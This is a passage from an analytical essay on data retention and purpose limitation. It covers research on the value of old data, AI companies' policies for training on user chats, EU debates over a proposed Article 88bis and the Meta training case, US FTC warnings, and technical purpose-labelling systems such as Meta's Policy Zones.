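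Keeping a short summary of a conversation and deleting the original may not reduce the danger. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 of the donated ChatGPT conversations, along with the notes about users that ChatGPT saves in its "memory" for later chats. A language model classified 21 per cent of the conversations as containing personal health data. ChatGPT saved more than 95 per cent of the notes without the user asking, and the notes tended to turn a passing symptom into a lasting fact about the person. Someone who once asked about a week of bad sleep may be recorded as an insomniac. Such a summary can be more damaging than the full conversation because it leaves out the context that would have shown the problem was minor.

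### What old data is worth

Personal data can be very valuable to the company that holds it. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, ran an experiment on more than half a million customers of the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. For a randomly chosen group, the site stopped using personal data to select the products on its home page. Clicks on those products fell by about three-quarters, and sales fell by even more. But the experiment removed all personal data, including what the customer looked at yesterday, so it doesn't show how much the oldest data is worth. A company would need to know that to decide whether to keep the files of people who left years ago.

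The best-known study of whether keeping data longer improves a service is Chiou and Tucker's *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017). Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search records from 13 months to 90 days, and Microsoft's Bing went from 18 months to six. Yahoo later extended its period to 18 months. Chiou and Tucker used these changes to test whether longer retention made searches more accurate. They judged accuracy by what people did after a search, since someone who searches again probably hasn't found what she wanted. They found little evidence that shorter retention had made results worse.

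This is good evidence because the companies changed their policies for reasons unrelated to the quality of their results, and because one of them changed its policy in both directions. But it concerns a service that receives an enormous amount of new data. If millions of people search for the weather every day, last year's searches add almost nothing. A search engine may learn more from old records about a rare disease that a few dozen people look up each year, and an average over all searches would hardly show the effect of deleting those records.

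Data also loses value because the world changes. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020) measured how well text from the discussion site Reddit helped a model predict the next word in newer text. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of the Reddit text were worth roughly as much as 50 megabytes of fresh text. They argue that adding old data can even make a model less accurate by teaching it patterns that no longer hold. The rate of decline must vary widely by subject. A customer's clothing preferences from 2019 are of little use to a shop now, but heart-rate data from that year should still be useful because hearts respond to climbing a steep hill as they did then.

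Another way to test the value of a long user history is to withhold part of it. Biega and colleagues (2020) did this with recommendation algorithms in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. On average, the recommendations got only slightly worse, but the decline was much larger for some users than for others. A company that deletes half of everyone's history could therefore satisfy most of its customers and still serve a minority badly.

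Zaman and Garimella also showed the model progressively longer stretches of each history. For gender and country, the first 5 per cent was typically enough for a correct guess that didn't change later. A company that wanted only those two facts could delete nearly everything else and lose very little, but the deletion would also do little to protect the user from having them guessed. When the model guessed age correctly, it typically needed about 70 per cent of the history first. People's open statements about themselves were spread fairly evenly, with about half of them in the first half of the history. Deleting half of someone's conversations would therefore remove about half of what she had said about herself, but much less of what a model could guess.

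The stronger case for keeping data rests on discoveries rather than improvements to existing services, and some of these discoveries would have been nearly impossible without old records. The US military keeps leftover blood serum from the HIV tests its members take when they join and regularly afterwards. Bjornevik and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis*, used these samples to study more than 10 million people over 20 years. They found 801 who had developed multiple sclerosis and had given enough samples. Of these, 35 had no sign of the Epstein-Barr virus, a very common infection, in their first sample, and all but one caught it before the disease began. Infection raised the risk of multiple sclerosis about 32 times.

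American parents have sued over stored newborn blood spots, but the spots have also been useful for research. In *Backtracking leukemia to birth* (1997), Gale and colleagues found the genetic fault behind three young children's leukaemia in the children's own spots. This showed that the disease had begun before birth, which no later sample could have proved. Without stored spots, researchers would have had to take blood from millions of healthy young people and wait two decades to reach the same result.

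The results are impressive, and nobody could have described either study when the blood was taken. They support the option-value argument better than Kaiser Permanente's medical records did, because the blood was left over from tests that were already finished. But the military's custodians kept their samples for health research and surveillance, recorded whose each sample was and when it was taken, and controlled who could use it. Neither study could have used a sample without a date or a link to later medical records. The running company's routes have dates but no link to medical records.

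The successes also don't show how often kept data proves useful, because researchers don't publish papers about the thousands of freezers that nobody opened. To estimate the value of a typical stockpile, someone would have to sample files that companies kept without a purpose and follow them for ten or twenty years. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect a lot from well-documented medical collections and rather little from old customer files.

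### A bet that suits the company and nobody else

Even a company that judged all of these chances correctly might keep data whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit once everyone affected is counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the running company holds the routes of 100,000 former users and that the yearly risk of someone stealing them, p, is 2 per cent. The chance of at least one theft in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t, which is about 18 per cent over ten years and about 33 per cent over twenty. This formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but it probably rises when nobody looks after the file.

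Suppose a theft would do $2 million of damage, or $20 per person on average. Most people would lose nothing, but a few would be burgled or stalked. The company would pay for a tenth of the damage through fines and compensation, and the former users would bear the rest. The company has a 5 per cent chance of finding a use for the routes within the ten years that is worth $2 million to it. Storage costs $1,000 a year.

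| Over ten years | For the company | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a new use | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Storage | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Expected damage from theft | −$36,600 | −$366,000 |
| Total | +$53,400 | −$276,000 |

Keeping the routes benefits the company, although on these figures it costs the company and its former users $276,000 between them. This can happen whenever the company counts only its own gains and losses, as companies usually do, even if nobody there is careless or malicious. The company would delete the routes if it had to pay for more than about a quarter of the damage from a theft, because its expected loss would then exceed the $90,000 it hopes to gain.

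The total benefit could also exceed the total cost. If the new use were a test for heart disease, the public might benefit far more than the company. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the test would have to be worth about $5.5 million to other people for the bet to break even overall. Some medical discoveries are worth far more than that, so a critic of stockpiling can't rely on arithmetic alone. But few plans for old customer data have a chance of producing that much value, and a company that uses the routes to sell shoe advertisements produces no comparable benefit for the public.

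The result also changes if the data loses value with age. Suppose about $50,000 of the $100,000 expected gain comes in the first year, and the gain halves every year after that. Each year of storage costs everyone combined about $41,000, nearly all of it from the risk of theft, so the routes are worth keeping for only one year. But the company's share of that cost is only about $5,000, so it would keep them for four years, until the expected gain from another year fell below its share. In the last three of those years, the risk would outweigh the expected gain, and the runners would bear most of that risk.

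## Is training an AI model a new purpose?

AI developers can make some use of almost any text that people have written, so old messages and posts have become valuable to companies that once had little reason to keep them. Whether a company may train on them depends on three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether "training AI" is specific enough to count as a purpose. The second is whether it is compatible with people's purpose in writing them. The third is whether the company has a legal basis, which even a compatible use needs. People disagree about whether that basis has to be consent or whether a chance to object is enough.

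### What chatbot companies do with conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The chats could include health details and uploaded files, and four of the companies appeared to train on children's chats too. These findings are uncertain because the policies often left out essential information, and because a company may do less than its policy allows.

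Anthropic had joined the others only that summer. Until then it hadn't trained its Claude models on consumers' chats unless, for example, a user sent feedback or the company's safety systems flagged a conversation. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they declined. It would keep the data of people who allowed training for up to five years, and everyone else's for 30 days, as before. The notice to existing users had a large button for accepting the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, for allowing training. Anthropic explained that a model takes 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data helps during that time. It also wanted to use the data to detect misuse better.

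The change covered new chats and any old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic left deleted chats out of future training. On the strict view, training on a chat started after the announcement isn't a new use of old data, because the company had already named training as a purpose. It still has to show that the purpose is specific enough and that it needs the data for five years. Resumed chats are more doubtful, because someone who adds one question to last spring's conversation about her divorce probably isn't thinking about the forty messages above it.

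Other companies' consumer terms in 2025 differed mainly in how long the companies kept chats. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off a setting. It normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, until a court order made it keep them. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even after the user deleted her history.

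Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all left business customers' data out of training unless those customers agreed, the opposite of the default for consumers. That suggests the consumer default has more to do with bargaining power than with what customers want.

European law wouldn't treat a setting that is on by default as consent, because the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. A company that trains on user data by default in Europe therefore needs a different legal basis, usually legitimate interest.

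### Is "training AI" specific enough?

The running company would have little trouble with this question, because a model that predicts heart disease has a single use. CNIL, the French data protection authority, advises that if a developer builds a system for one known use with a specific purpose, the training has a specific purpose too. In its example, an organisation collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures how crowded the trains are.

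A purpose is harder to state for a general-purpose model, because the developer may sell the same model to a bank, a school and a novelist and can't list everything they will do with it. CNIL lets the developer describe the model instead of its uses. The description must include the type of system and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. For example, a company could say that it is developing a large language model that answers questions, writes text and code, translates and summarises. Saying "development and improvement of an AI system" would not be enough, nor would naming a generative model without listing its capabilities.

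CNIL also rejects "development of a model to identify a person's age", because it doesn't state the type of system. That seems odd, since most people would learn more from that description than from "computer vision model".

In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation that set out its emerging views, the ICO (the British regulator) is just as sceptical of "developing a generative AI model" as a purpose. It argues that a developer with such a broad purpose will struggle to show why it needs particular kinds of personal data, or how its interests outweigh people's rights. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define early on than later, but still expects a developer to consider the model's functions and the kinds of products that could come from it.

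The ICO and CNIL differ on how much one purpose can cover. The ICO treats collecting web data, training a model on it and building an application on the model as different purposes. CNIL also treats development and deployment as separate operations, each with its own legal basis and retention period. But when the developer already knows how the model will be used, CNIL allows the purpose of the deployment to determine the purpose of the development. A developer who followed the ICO's approach would have to justify itself at more points, and outsiders could object at each one.

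In *Opinion 28/2024*, requested by the Irish regulator, the EDPB took a position close to the French one. It suggested that a developer's description of its purpose could include the type of model, the model's expected functions and anything else the developer already knew about how people would use it.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 on web scraping, the automated copying of information from websites, confirm that purpose limitation applies to text copied for AI training. The EDPB recommends that developers define precise criteria for what they collect, consider using artificial data instead, exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible. But the guidelines don't cover a company's own data, such as its users' chats, or data brokers who scrape the web and hold the results for others without planning to train models themselves.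 Those brokers are probably the AI industry's clearest example of keeping data for unspecified future use, since their future customers will choose the purposes.

CNIL's requirement gives people some idea of what a company is building. It does much less to limit which data the company can use, because nearly any text could help a model answer questions and write letters. The developer could cite that purpose to justify keeping a customer service complaint, a forum post from 2009 and a message to a dying friend. Meta's advertising purpose was similarly broad, and the Court of Justice had to rely on proportionality to limit Meta's use of data. CNIL also recommends, but doesn't require, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and the functions they have ruled out. These additions would make the purpose much more informative. For example, a developer that had ruled out medical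 predictions would find it harder to explain why it needed people's heart rates.

A defender of general-purpose models could reply that general use is itself the purpose, and that nobody expects a public library to list its readers' questions before buying a book. The German census judgment offers some support, since it allowed open-ended storage for statistics, but only with strict confidentiality and early anonymisation. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a developer would need good evidence that its model doesn't reveal people's information to claim the same treatment.

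Under the regulators' approach, a developer can name training a particular kind of model as a purpose. That doesn't help a company that keeps old messages because it might train some model one day, since CNIL expects the purpose to be clear from the start of a project and this company has no project. The ICO would also require a developer who reuses a dataset to train a second model to consider whether the new training is compatible with the original reason for collecting the data.

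### Is training compatible with why people wrote the messages?

European regulators have given less guidance on this question. The EDPB said *Opinion 28/2024* didn't analyse compatibility, though it acknowledged that compatibility could matter for AI models. The ICO gives more guidance, and treats what people could reasonably expect when the processing of their data began as a key factor. It thinks the assessment may be easier for a company that deals directly with the people concerned, and that other developers could use publicity campaigns, prominent privacy notices and anonymisation.

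This advice is in tension with a test based on what people expected when the processing began, because a campaign in 2026 can't change what someone expected when she wrote to her sister in 2011. The campaign is still a safeguard, since it can be used to inform her of the plan and give her a chance to refuse.

The strength of the company's case depends heavily on which messages it wants. If a chatbot company uses last month's conversations to correct mistakes in the same chatbot, the new use is closely linked to the original one. Most users probably also know by now that such companies train on chats, though the chats may be very intimate. A public photo caption from 2011 is only weakly linked to training a general-purpose model, but its writer chose to make it public. A private message from the same year is also weakly linked, and its writer did not make it public. The five factors of the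 compatibility test would distinguish between these cases, which a single rule for "AI training" would treat alike.

The developer's best argument is functional separation, because training needn't involve decisions about anyone in the data. A language model trained on a million letters learns how people write letters, and any one writer's letter usually makes little difference. If the developer removes names, filters out sensitive passages and tests that the model doesn't repeat what it has memorised, the risk to each writer may be very small. The argument is much weaker for a model built to profile people, such as one that scores the former runners' health.

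On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request by a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia to stop Meta from training its AI on user data. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would use the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, including posts from earlier years, and their exchanges with its AI assistant.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI, and that no milder method would have worked as well because Meta needed a great deal of data and couldn't practicably anonymise all of it. It also found that users' interests didn't outweigh Meta's, because the posts were already public, Meta had removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court had more doubts about posts from before Meta first announced its plans in 2024, since their writers had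 less reason to expect this use, but it thought the safeguards were enough.

The ruling helps companies that hold old public posts, but it covers less than it may seem. The court made only a summary assessment, as courts do in urgent proceedings, and Meta hadn't proposed to train on private messages between users. The judges gave a lot of weight to the right to object. That right helps only people who hear about the plan in time, and someone who forgot about her Facebook account in 2014 may never have seen the notice.

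Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its main regulator. At the Commission's request, Meta had paused an earlier version of the plan in June 2024. Meta then made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and the Commission didn't oppose the revised plan. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this approach. Between 2021 and 2025, the Commission discussed a rising number of AI products with companies before the companies began processing any data. The companies took part voluntarily, and the discussions were separate from formal inquiries.

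This can protect people well, since it is easier to change a plan than to remove data from a finished model. But discussions like these don't produce a judgment that anyone can read and challenge. A user who wants to know why her regulator allowed a company to train on her posts learns less from them than she would from a formal decision.

### Consent or a right to object

On the consent view, a person who wrote a message to a friend has a claim over what happens to it, and a company ignores that claim if it trains on the message because she didn't respond to a notice. Letting her opt out puts the burden on the wrong person, since she has to notice the email, understand it, find the form and do this again for every company that holds her data. Many people also never change default settings, so if most users leave the training switch on, they may approve or may just have been busy.

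Users' consent would not cover everyone in the data, though, because people discuss each other in their messages. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her brother with his drinking can agree to the company's use of her own words, but she can't agree on his behalf. A developer that had to get consent from everyone in its data could hardly train on conversations. Some critics would accept that result, while supporters of training would say it shows that consent can't be the right test for text in which so many people appear. An objection form doesn't help the brother either, since he doesn't know about the chat. The developer could protect him only by filtering the data or not training on the chat.

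A right to object is more defensible if people get enough notice and the company has to accept every refusal. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB said that an unconditional opt-out and a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it could both help tip the balance towards the developer. It also warned that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that people expected it. The delay matters because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, so refusing after training is much less useful.

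Some people find it hard to refuse even if they know about the plan. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by a federation of education unions, objects to proposals that would let companies use students' and teachers' data to develop AI. A pupil can't easily avoid the software her school uses, so a privacy notice or consent form gives her little protection.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

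The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would have settled which legal basis AI developers can use. The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), quotes a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would have let companies rely on legitimate interest for the "development and operation of an AI system". According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to show that they needed the data and that people's rights didn't outweigh their own interest. They would also have had to give people an unconditional right to object.

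Member state governments removed the article from their draft of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was too strong, because deleting a proposed article leaves existing law unchanged. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* points out that practitioners had been assuming they could rely on legitimate interest, and could cite *Opinion 28/2024* in support. The governments also went further than the regulators. Agence Europe reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the article in February on condition that it came with safeguards.

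The idea returned within weeks. Tar and Newman (2026) reported that a draft of 21 May added language suggesting that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. This time the governments put it in a recital, which can influence how courts interpret a law but doesn't bind in the same way as an article, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes. The governments were due to agree their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

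Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency. Its draft, leaked in September, turned the recital back into an article, now numbered 88bis. In *KI* (2026), the campaign group noyb, which Max Schrems founded, called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

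The Council adopted its position (document ST 14756/26) on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but noyb has written that the text passed with Germany's support. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Germany's main complaint, according to Cornelißen, was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. noyb had also published German proposals from before the vote that would have further restricted people's rights against AI companies.

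Parliament hasn't yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found the political groups still far apart in October. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 88bis has no legal force.

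### The case for Article 88bis

Supporters of the article mostly argue for legal certainty. If companies can already rely on legitimate interest, a clear rule would spare them from guessing how each country's regulator will apply a long and heavily qualified opinion. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counts the original Article 88c as a gain because doubt about the law had hindered AI development in Europe. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), which the Hungarian technology association published in September, argued that a recital would leave national authorities free to interpret the law differently. That worry is reasonable, because Meta can afford to defend its plans in a court in Cologne, while a small company with the same legal advice may drop its project.

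A second argument is that requiring consent would make models worse in ways that hurt the public. People who agree to share their data aren't a random sample, so a developer may get too little text from older people or speakers of small languages. CERRE lists linguistic diversity and reducing bias among the interests that developers share with the people in the data. An Estonian who never answers requests for consent may still want a chatbot that writes good Estonian. Each person also contributes very little to a large model, so if the safeguards work, they risk little by being included and get some of the benefit.

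The argument from certainty is weaker than it first appears, because Article 88bis would only confirm that a company may apply the balancing test, which most lawyers already believed. It wouldn't tell the company whether its own project passes. Even Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster who advises companies, thought the Commission's original changes on AI training would "create more issues than they simplify", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

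The argument about quality is better, but it supports training under good safeguards more than using everything a company has. Estonian text from public sources might work as well as old private messages. Supporters also tend to assume that European developers would gain most. noyb expects large American companies to gain most, because they have far more stored data and money. A clearer rule might help a European start-up a little but help Google much more.

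*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services. Although they might be expected to welcome simpler rules, 64 per cent opposed letting organisations develop and run AI systems on personal data without first obtaining consent. The result is hard to interpret because companies can already do this in some cases under current law. Some respondents may have been objecting to legitimate interest itself rather than to the proposed change.

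### Would it free decades of stored data?

In *AI* (2026), published two days after the Council's decision, noyb claims that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It also claims that large technology companies could then use everything they have collected over the past decades with virtually no restrictions. The first claim is about the legal basis and the second is about old data, and they need separate answers.

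On the legal basis, noyb takes the text to mean that a company's interest in AI would automatically outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the balancing test, because Article 88bis refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes that test. Fernandez (2026), in *RGPD et IA*, a guide by a French web agency, adds that under recital 33a, developing or operating AI is not a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would have to name a concrete aim, such as detecting fraud. If so, the processing would not be "automatically lawful". noyb may still be right about the effect in practice, because judges would know, when weighing a company's interest against a user's, that the legislature had singled out AI.

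noyb also dismisses the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, as duties that companies already have. That is true of companies that rely on legitimate interest. But according to Cornelißen, the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis, and at present it doesn't cover processing that a company justifies by a contract. In another respect the Council's version may be weaker than the Commission's, which promised an unconditional right. The GDPR's ordinary right to object requires people to give reasons connected with their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

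noyb's claim about old data conflicts with the rule that having a legal basis doesn't satisfy purpose limitation. The Commission's 2012 draft would have weakened that rule, but Article 88bis, as Cornelißen and Fernandez describe it, is about the legal basis only. A platform that wanted to train on messages from 2011 would therefore still have to show that training was compatible with its original purpose for collecting them, and explain why it still had them. Article 88bis also wouldn't excuse the running company for keeping its routes for years after they had served their purpose.

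A company could argue that it can skip the compatibility test because Article 88bis is itself a law permitting the new use, but this argument is probably weak. The GDPR lets a law authorise an incompatible purpose only if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, which can include the EU's economic interests. An article that merely confirms that companies may rely on legitimate interest doesn't seem to be such a law. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by stating in the text that the compatibility test still applies.

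The health model would face another obstacle, because the Council's exception for sensitive data, as Cornelißen describes it, covers only information that turns up incidentally in training data. A company may not gather such data deliberately. It must delete any it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it from appearing in the model's output or reaching anyone else. The running company would link routes to medical records on purpose, so it couldn't use this exception.

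noyb has a stronger case about public text that other companies copy. Purpose limitation ties a platform to the purpose it gave its users. An AI developer that scrapes the same public posts is collecting them for the first time, so it can name training as its original purpose. It still needs a legal basis, and that is what Article 88bis would make easier to claim. The odd result is that a stranger could find it easier to train on someone's old posts than the company she gave them to. If the platform handed over the posts itself, though, that would be a further use of its data, and it would have to pass the compatibility test.

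The Council's proposed Article 25a could matter as much for stockpiles as Article 88bis. Under it, data in which codes replace people's names would not count as personal data for a third party who can't identify those people. The running company could then give coded routes to an AI developer, and the GDPR might not apply to what the developer did with them. The company would still need a purpose and a legal basis for sharing the routes. But because the rule depends on the recipient being unable to identify people, it will protect them less as the recipient's tools improve.

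noyb is therefore right to expect that companies would train on more personal data under the Council's text, but "virtually no restrictions" is an exaggeration. The remaining restrictions on old data would come mainly from purpose limitation and storage limitation, and they would be worth little if regulators allowed companies to describe their original purpose as "improving our services".

### Changing the terms afterwards in the United States

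The United States has no general federal law that requires private companies to use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, but a company's own promises can limit what it does with the data. In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They warned AI companies that a company could break the law if it began to share people's data or train AI on it and disclosed this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy.

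The warning took a theory the FTC had applied to the reading-course company Gateway Learning in 2004 and extended it to a new use. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had widened its right to share customers' data, including data it already held, without properly telling them. The company settled.

The word "quietly" leaves companies considerable leeway. A company that announces a change openly, applies it only to new data and lets people refuse is probably safe. Anthropic's 2025 announcement roughly fit that description, though its treatment of resumed chats and its use of a switch that was on by default are open to criticism. It is harder to judge a company that announces the change prominently but applies it to ten years of old messages and treats continued use of the service as consent. The staff's warning suggests that companies can't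 freely rewrite old promises, but it isn't a binding rule and doesn't specify how much notice would be enough.

California comes closer to the European approach. Its privacy law requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose the company collected it for, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under the regulations, this depends partly on what consumers reasonably expect. A Californian could therefore object to AI training that she had no reason to expect, even if the company never promised not to do it.

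In most other states, much depends on what the company wrote years ago. If the running company had promised in 2015 to use its customers' routes only for maps, the FTC could accuse it of breaking that promise by training a health model on the routes. If it had reserved the right to use them for "any business purpose", customers would have a much weaker complaint under American law, even though the company would be using their routes in the same way.

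## Can a purpose be enforced after data is stored or trained on?

A company that promised in 2015 to use people's routes only for maps needs a way to keep that promise after engineers have spent years copying the routes between systems. Every view except a ban on keeping data assumes that somebody can control later uses. The case for regulating uses depends most on this assumption, but naming a purpose in advance doesn't protect anyone either if the data holder's staff can't tell which data the purpose covers.

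### How purpose labels work

In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM proposed building purpose limitation into the database itself. They took the name from the doctors' oath of confidentiality. They sketched a design for other researchers to develop, using an imaginary online bookseller as an example.

The bookseller's system attaches purposes to each record when it collects the data. Alice wants the shop to forget her once she has her books, so her records carry only the purpose "purchase". Bob likes getting suggestions, so his also carry "registration" and "recommendations". For each purpose, separate tables list the kinds of data it covers, which staff may use that data, who outside the company may receive it, and how long the shop keeps it.

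Anyone who queries the database has to declare a purpose. Before running the query, the system checks that the person may act for that purpose and that the purpose covers every field requested. While the query runs, the system shows only records tagged with that purpose, so a query for "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's. Afterwards it compares the results with past queries of the same kind and flags anything unusual.

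The last check is there because an employee can lie about her purpose. In the example, Mallory is a dishonest customer service employee. The system won't give her credit card numbers, because her department doesn't need them. But it can't deny her customers' email addresses for that reason, because customer service uses them to answer questions about orders. If she asks for every customer's email address, the system detects that her request differs from those of her colleagues, who normally look up only people with unfinished orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day. It might never detect an employee who took ten addresses a day.

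In the running app, the routes would carry the label "maps", and a query for the health model would return nothing. That would stop an engineer acting alone, but not the company's management, which writes the tables and can add "health research" at any time. Data stockpiled for unspecified future use also has no purpose to put on the label. The company could mark the old routes "no use until approved", which would at least require a decision before anyone used them, but whoever ran the company at the time would make that decision.

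Labels also have to cover what people do with data after they get it. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary access control system checks a request once and doesn't control what happens afterwards. Usage control keeps checking while someone is using the data and can withdraw permission if circumstances change. Existing usage control systems haven't generally dealt with purposes, so van Binsbergen and colleagues designed an extension based on the GDPR.

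Their software contains the general rules, for example that a legal obligation can be a basis for processing. Privacy experts make the judgements about each case, such as which legal basis applies and whether the company has told people about the purpose. The software then either constructs an argument that the processing is lawful and authorises it, or reports that it isn't lawful, and the experts have to think again. It also records their judgements and periodically cancels them, which forces a fresh review.

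This seems a sensible division of work, since no program can determine whether predicting heart disease is compatible with drawing maps. But the system will authorise a use that an expert has wrongly called compatible, and the expert usually works for the company that wants to use the data.

### Facebook's memo and Meta's labels

In 2021 engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote an internal document about the privacy laws the company faced. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) published extracts from a leaked copy. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink that the company had poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. Purpose limitation more or less consists of commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", and TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes,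 leak suggests* quotes the engineers' admission that the company couldn't confidently make them.

A spokesperson replied that the document left out the company's extensive privacy controls and so didn't show that it was breaking the law. This is a fair point, and engineers proposing new systems have a reason to dwell on the faults of the old ones. But testimony in a lawsuit the following year supported the document's account. According to The Intercept (2022), a court-appointed expert asked two senior engineers what personal data about 55 Facebook subsystems held. One of them, Eugene Zarashaw, didn't believe any single person could answer, and said even a team would need significant effort to do so. Diagrams of where data went were rare, and the code was often the only documentation. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it was no surprise that one engineer didn't know where all the data was. But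 the court was trying to find out what data the company held on the people suing it, and nobody could readily provide that information.

Meta has since built a labelling system called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains it with the example of "banana data", which engineers may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. The engineers label the data at its source and trace where it goes. They give the same label to destinations that serve an allowed purpose and cut off the flow to those that don't. If a traced flow turns out to carry no banana data, they record it as an exception. The system only logs violations until they finish. They then switch it to enforcement, and it blocks new code from writing banana data anywhere without the label.

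Meta (2025) describes the version for the company's data warehouse, where it does much of its analysis and AI training. Before each query runs, a program works out which tables it draws on and where the result will go, and blocks the query unless the result is at least as restricted as its sources. The program examines tens of millions of data flows a day. Models are labeled too. Meta trains spam filters on information about messages, such as when they were delivered, but not on what they say. The training job gets the same label as the data it reads, and so does the finished filter.

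Meta can therefore apparently now do much of what its engineers said it couldn't do in 2021. But this is the company's own account, which covers how much the system checks and not how much it misses. Meta also admits that the system has trouble tracking data through programs written in general-purpose languages, so the company still stores the data for some of these programs separately. It also says that labels can spread too far, because a query that touches restricted data only in passing makes everything computed from it restricted as well. Engineers therefore need a way to remove labels, which Meta calls reclassification. Meta's rules allow this on grounds that can include a review by human experts or a mathematical technique for hiding individuals. Still, each reclassification ends a purpose limit because the company decided that the limit no longer mattered.

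The system was also expensive. Integrating it took years, and a single requirement can occupy hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta employee, was about early versions that didn't work. A small running company couldn't afford a similar system, though it would also have far fewer places to look for its routes.

### Why deletion is easier to check than restraint

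Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the running company has kept its promise to use old routes only for maps. She can read the logs, but they don't cover any copy that somebody exported before the logging began. They also don't cover future use, so she has to keep checking for as long as the data exists.

If the company instead promised to delete the routes, she would only have to look for data that shouldn't be there. She could open a few test accounts, record some runs, close the accounts and search for the routes after the deletion date. A single surviving route would prove that the company had broken its promise. No similar test would show that an analyst had used the routes for something else. Agrawal and colleagues suggested planting false customer records with working email addresses, so that a message to one of them would reveal a theft. This would catch a thief who sells the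 addresses to advertisers, but not an employee who only reads the file.

Deletion also prevents misuse by people who never made the promise, such as a new owner, but it isn't simple. Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that a record removed from its table remains in the logs and in the saved copies that a database uses to recover from a crash. One common remedy is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data should be deleted, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This doesn't remove unencrypted copies, such as the one Digi made for testing, and a company can't be sure it has deleted everything if it can't trace where its data went.

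Automatic deletion can also fail to limit storage when a purpose lasts for years. The imaginary bookseller's system keeps each record until its longest-lasting purpose expires. It deletes Alice's order after a month but keeps Bob's for ten years because he wanted recommendations.

### What a model remembers

A trained model consists of numerical parameters, and each example in the training data slightly changes a great many of them. The model therefore doesn't contain routes or messages as separate records that someone could label or delete. If a company deletes the data after training, mostly general patterns remain in the model, but models also memorise some of their training data.

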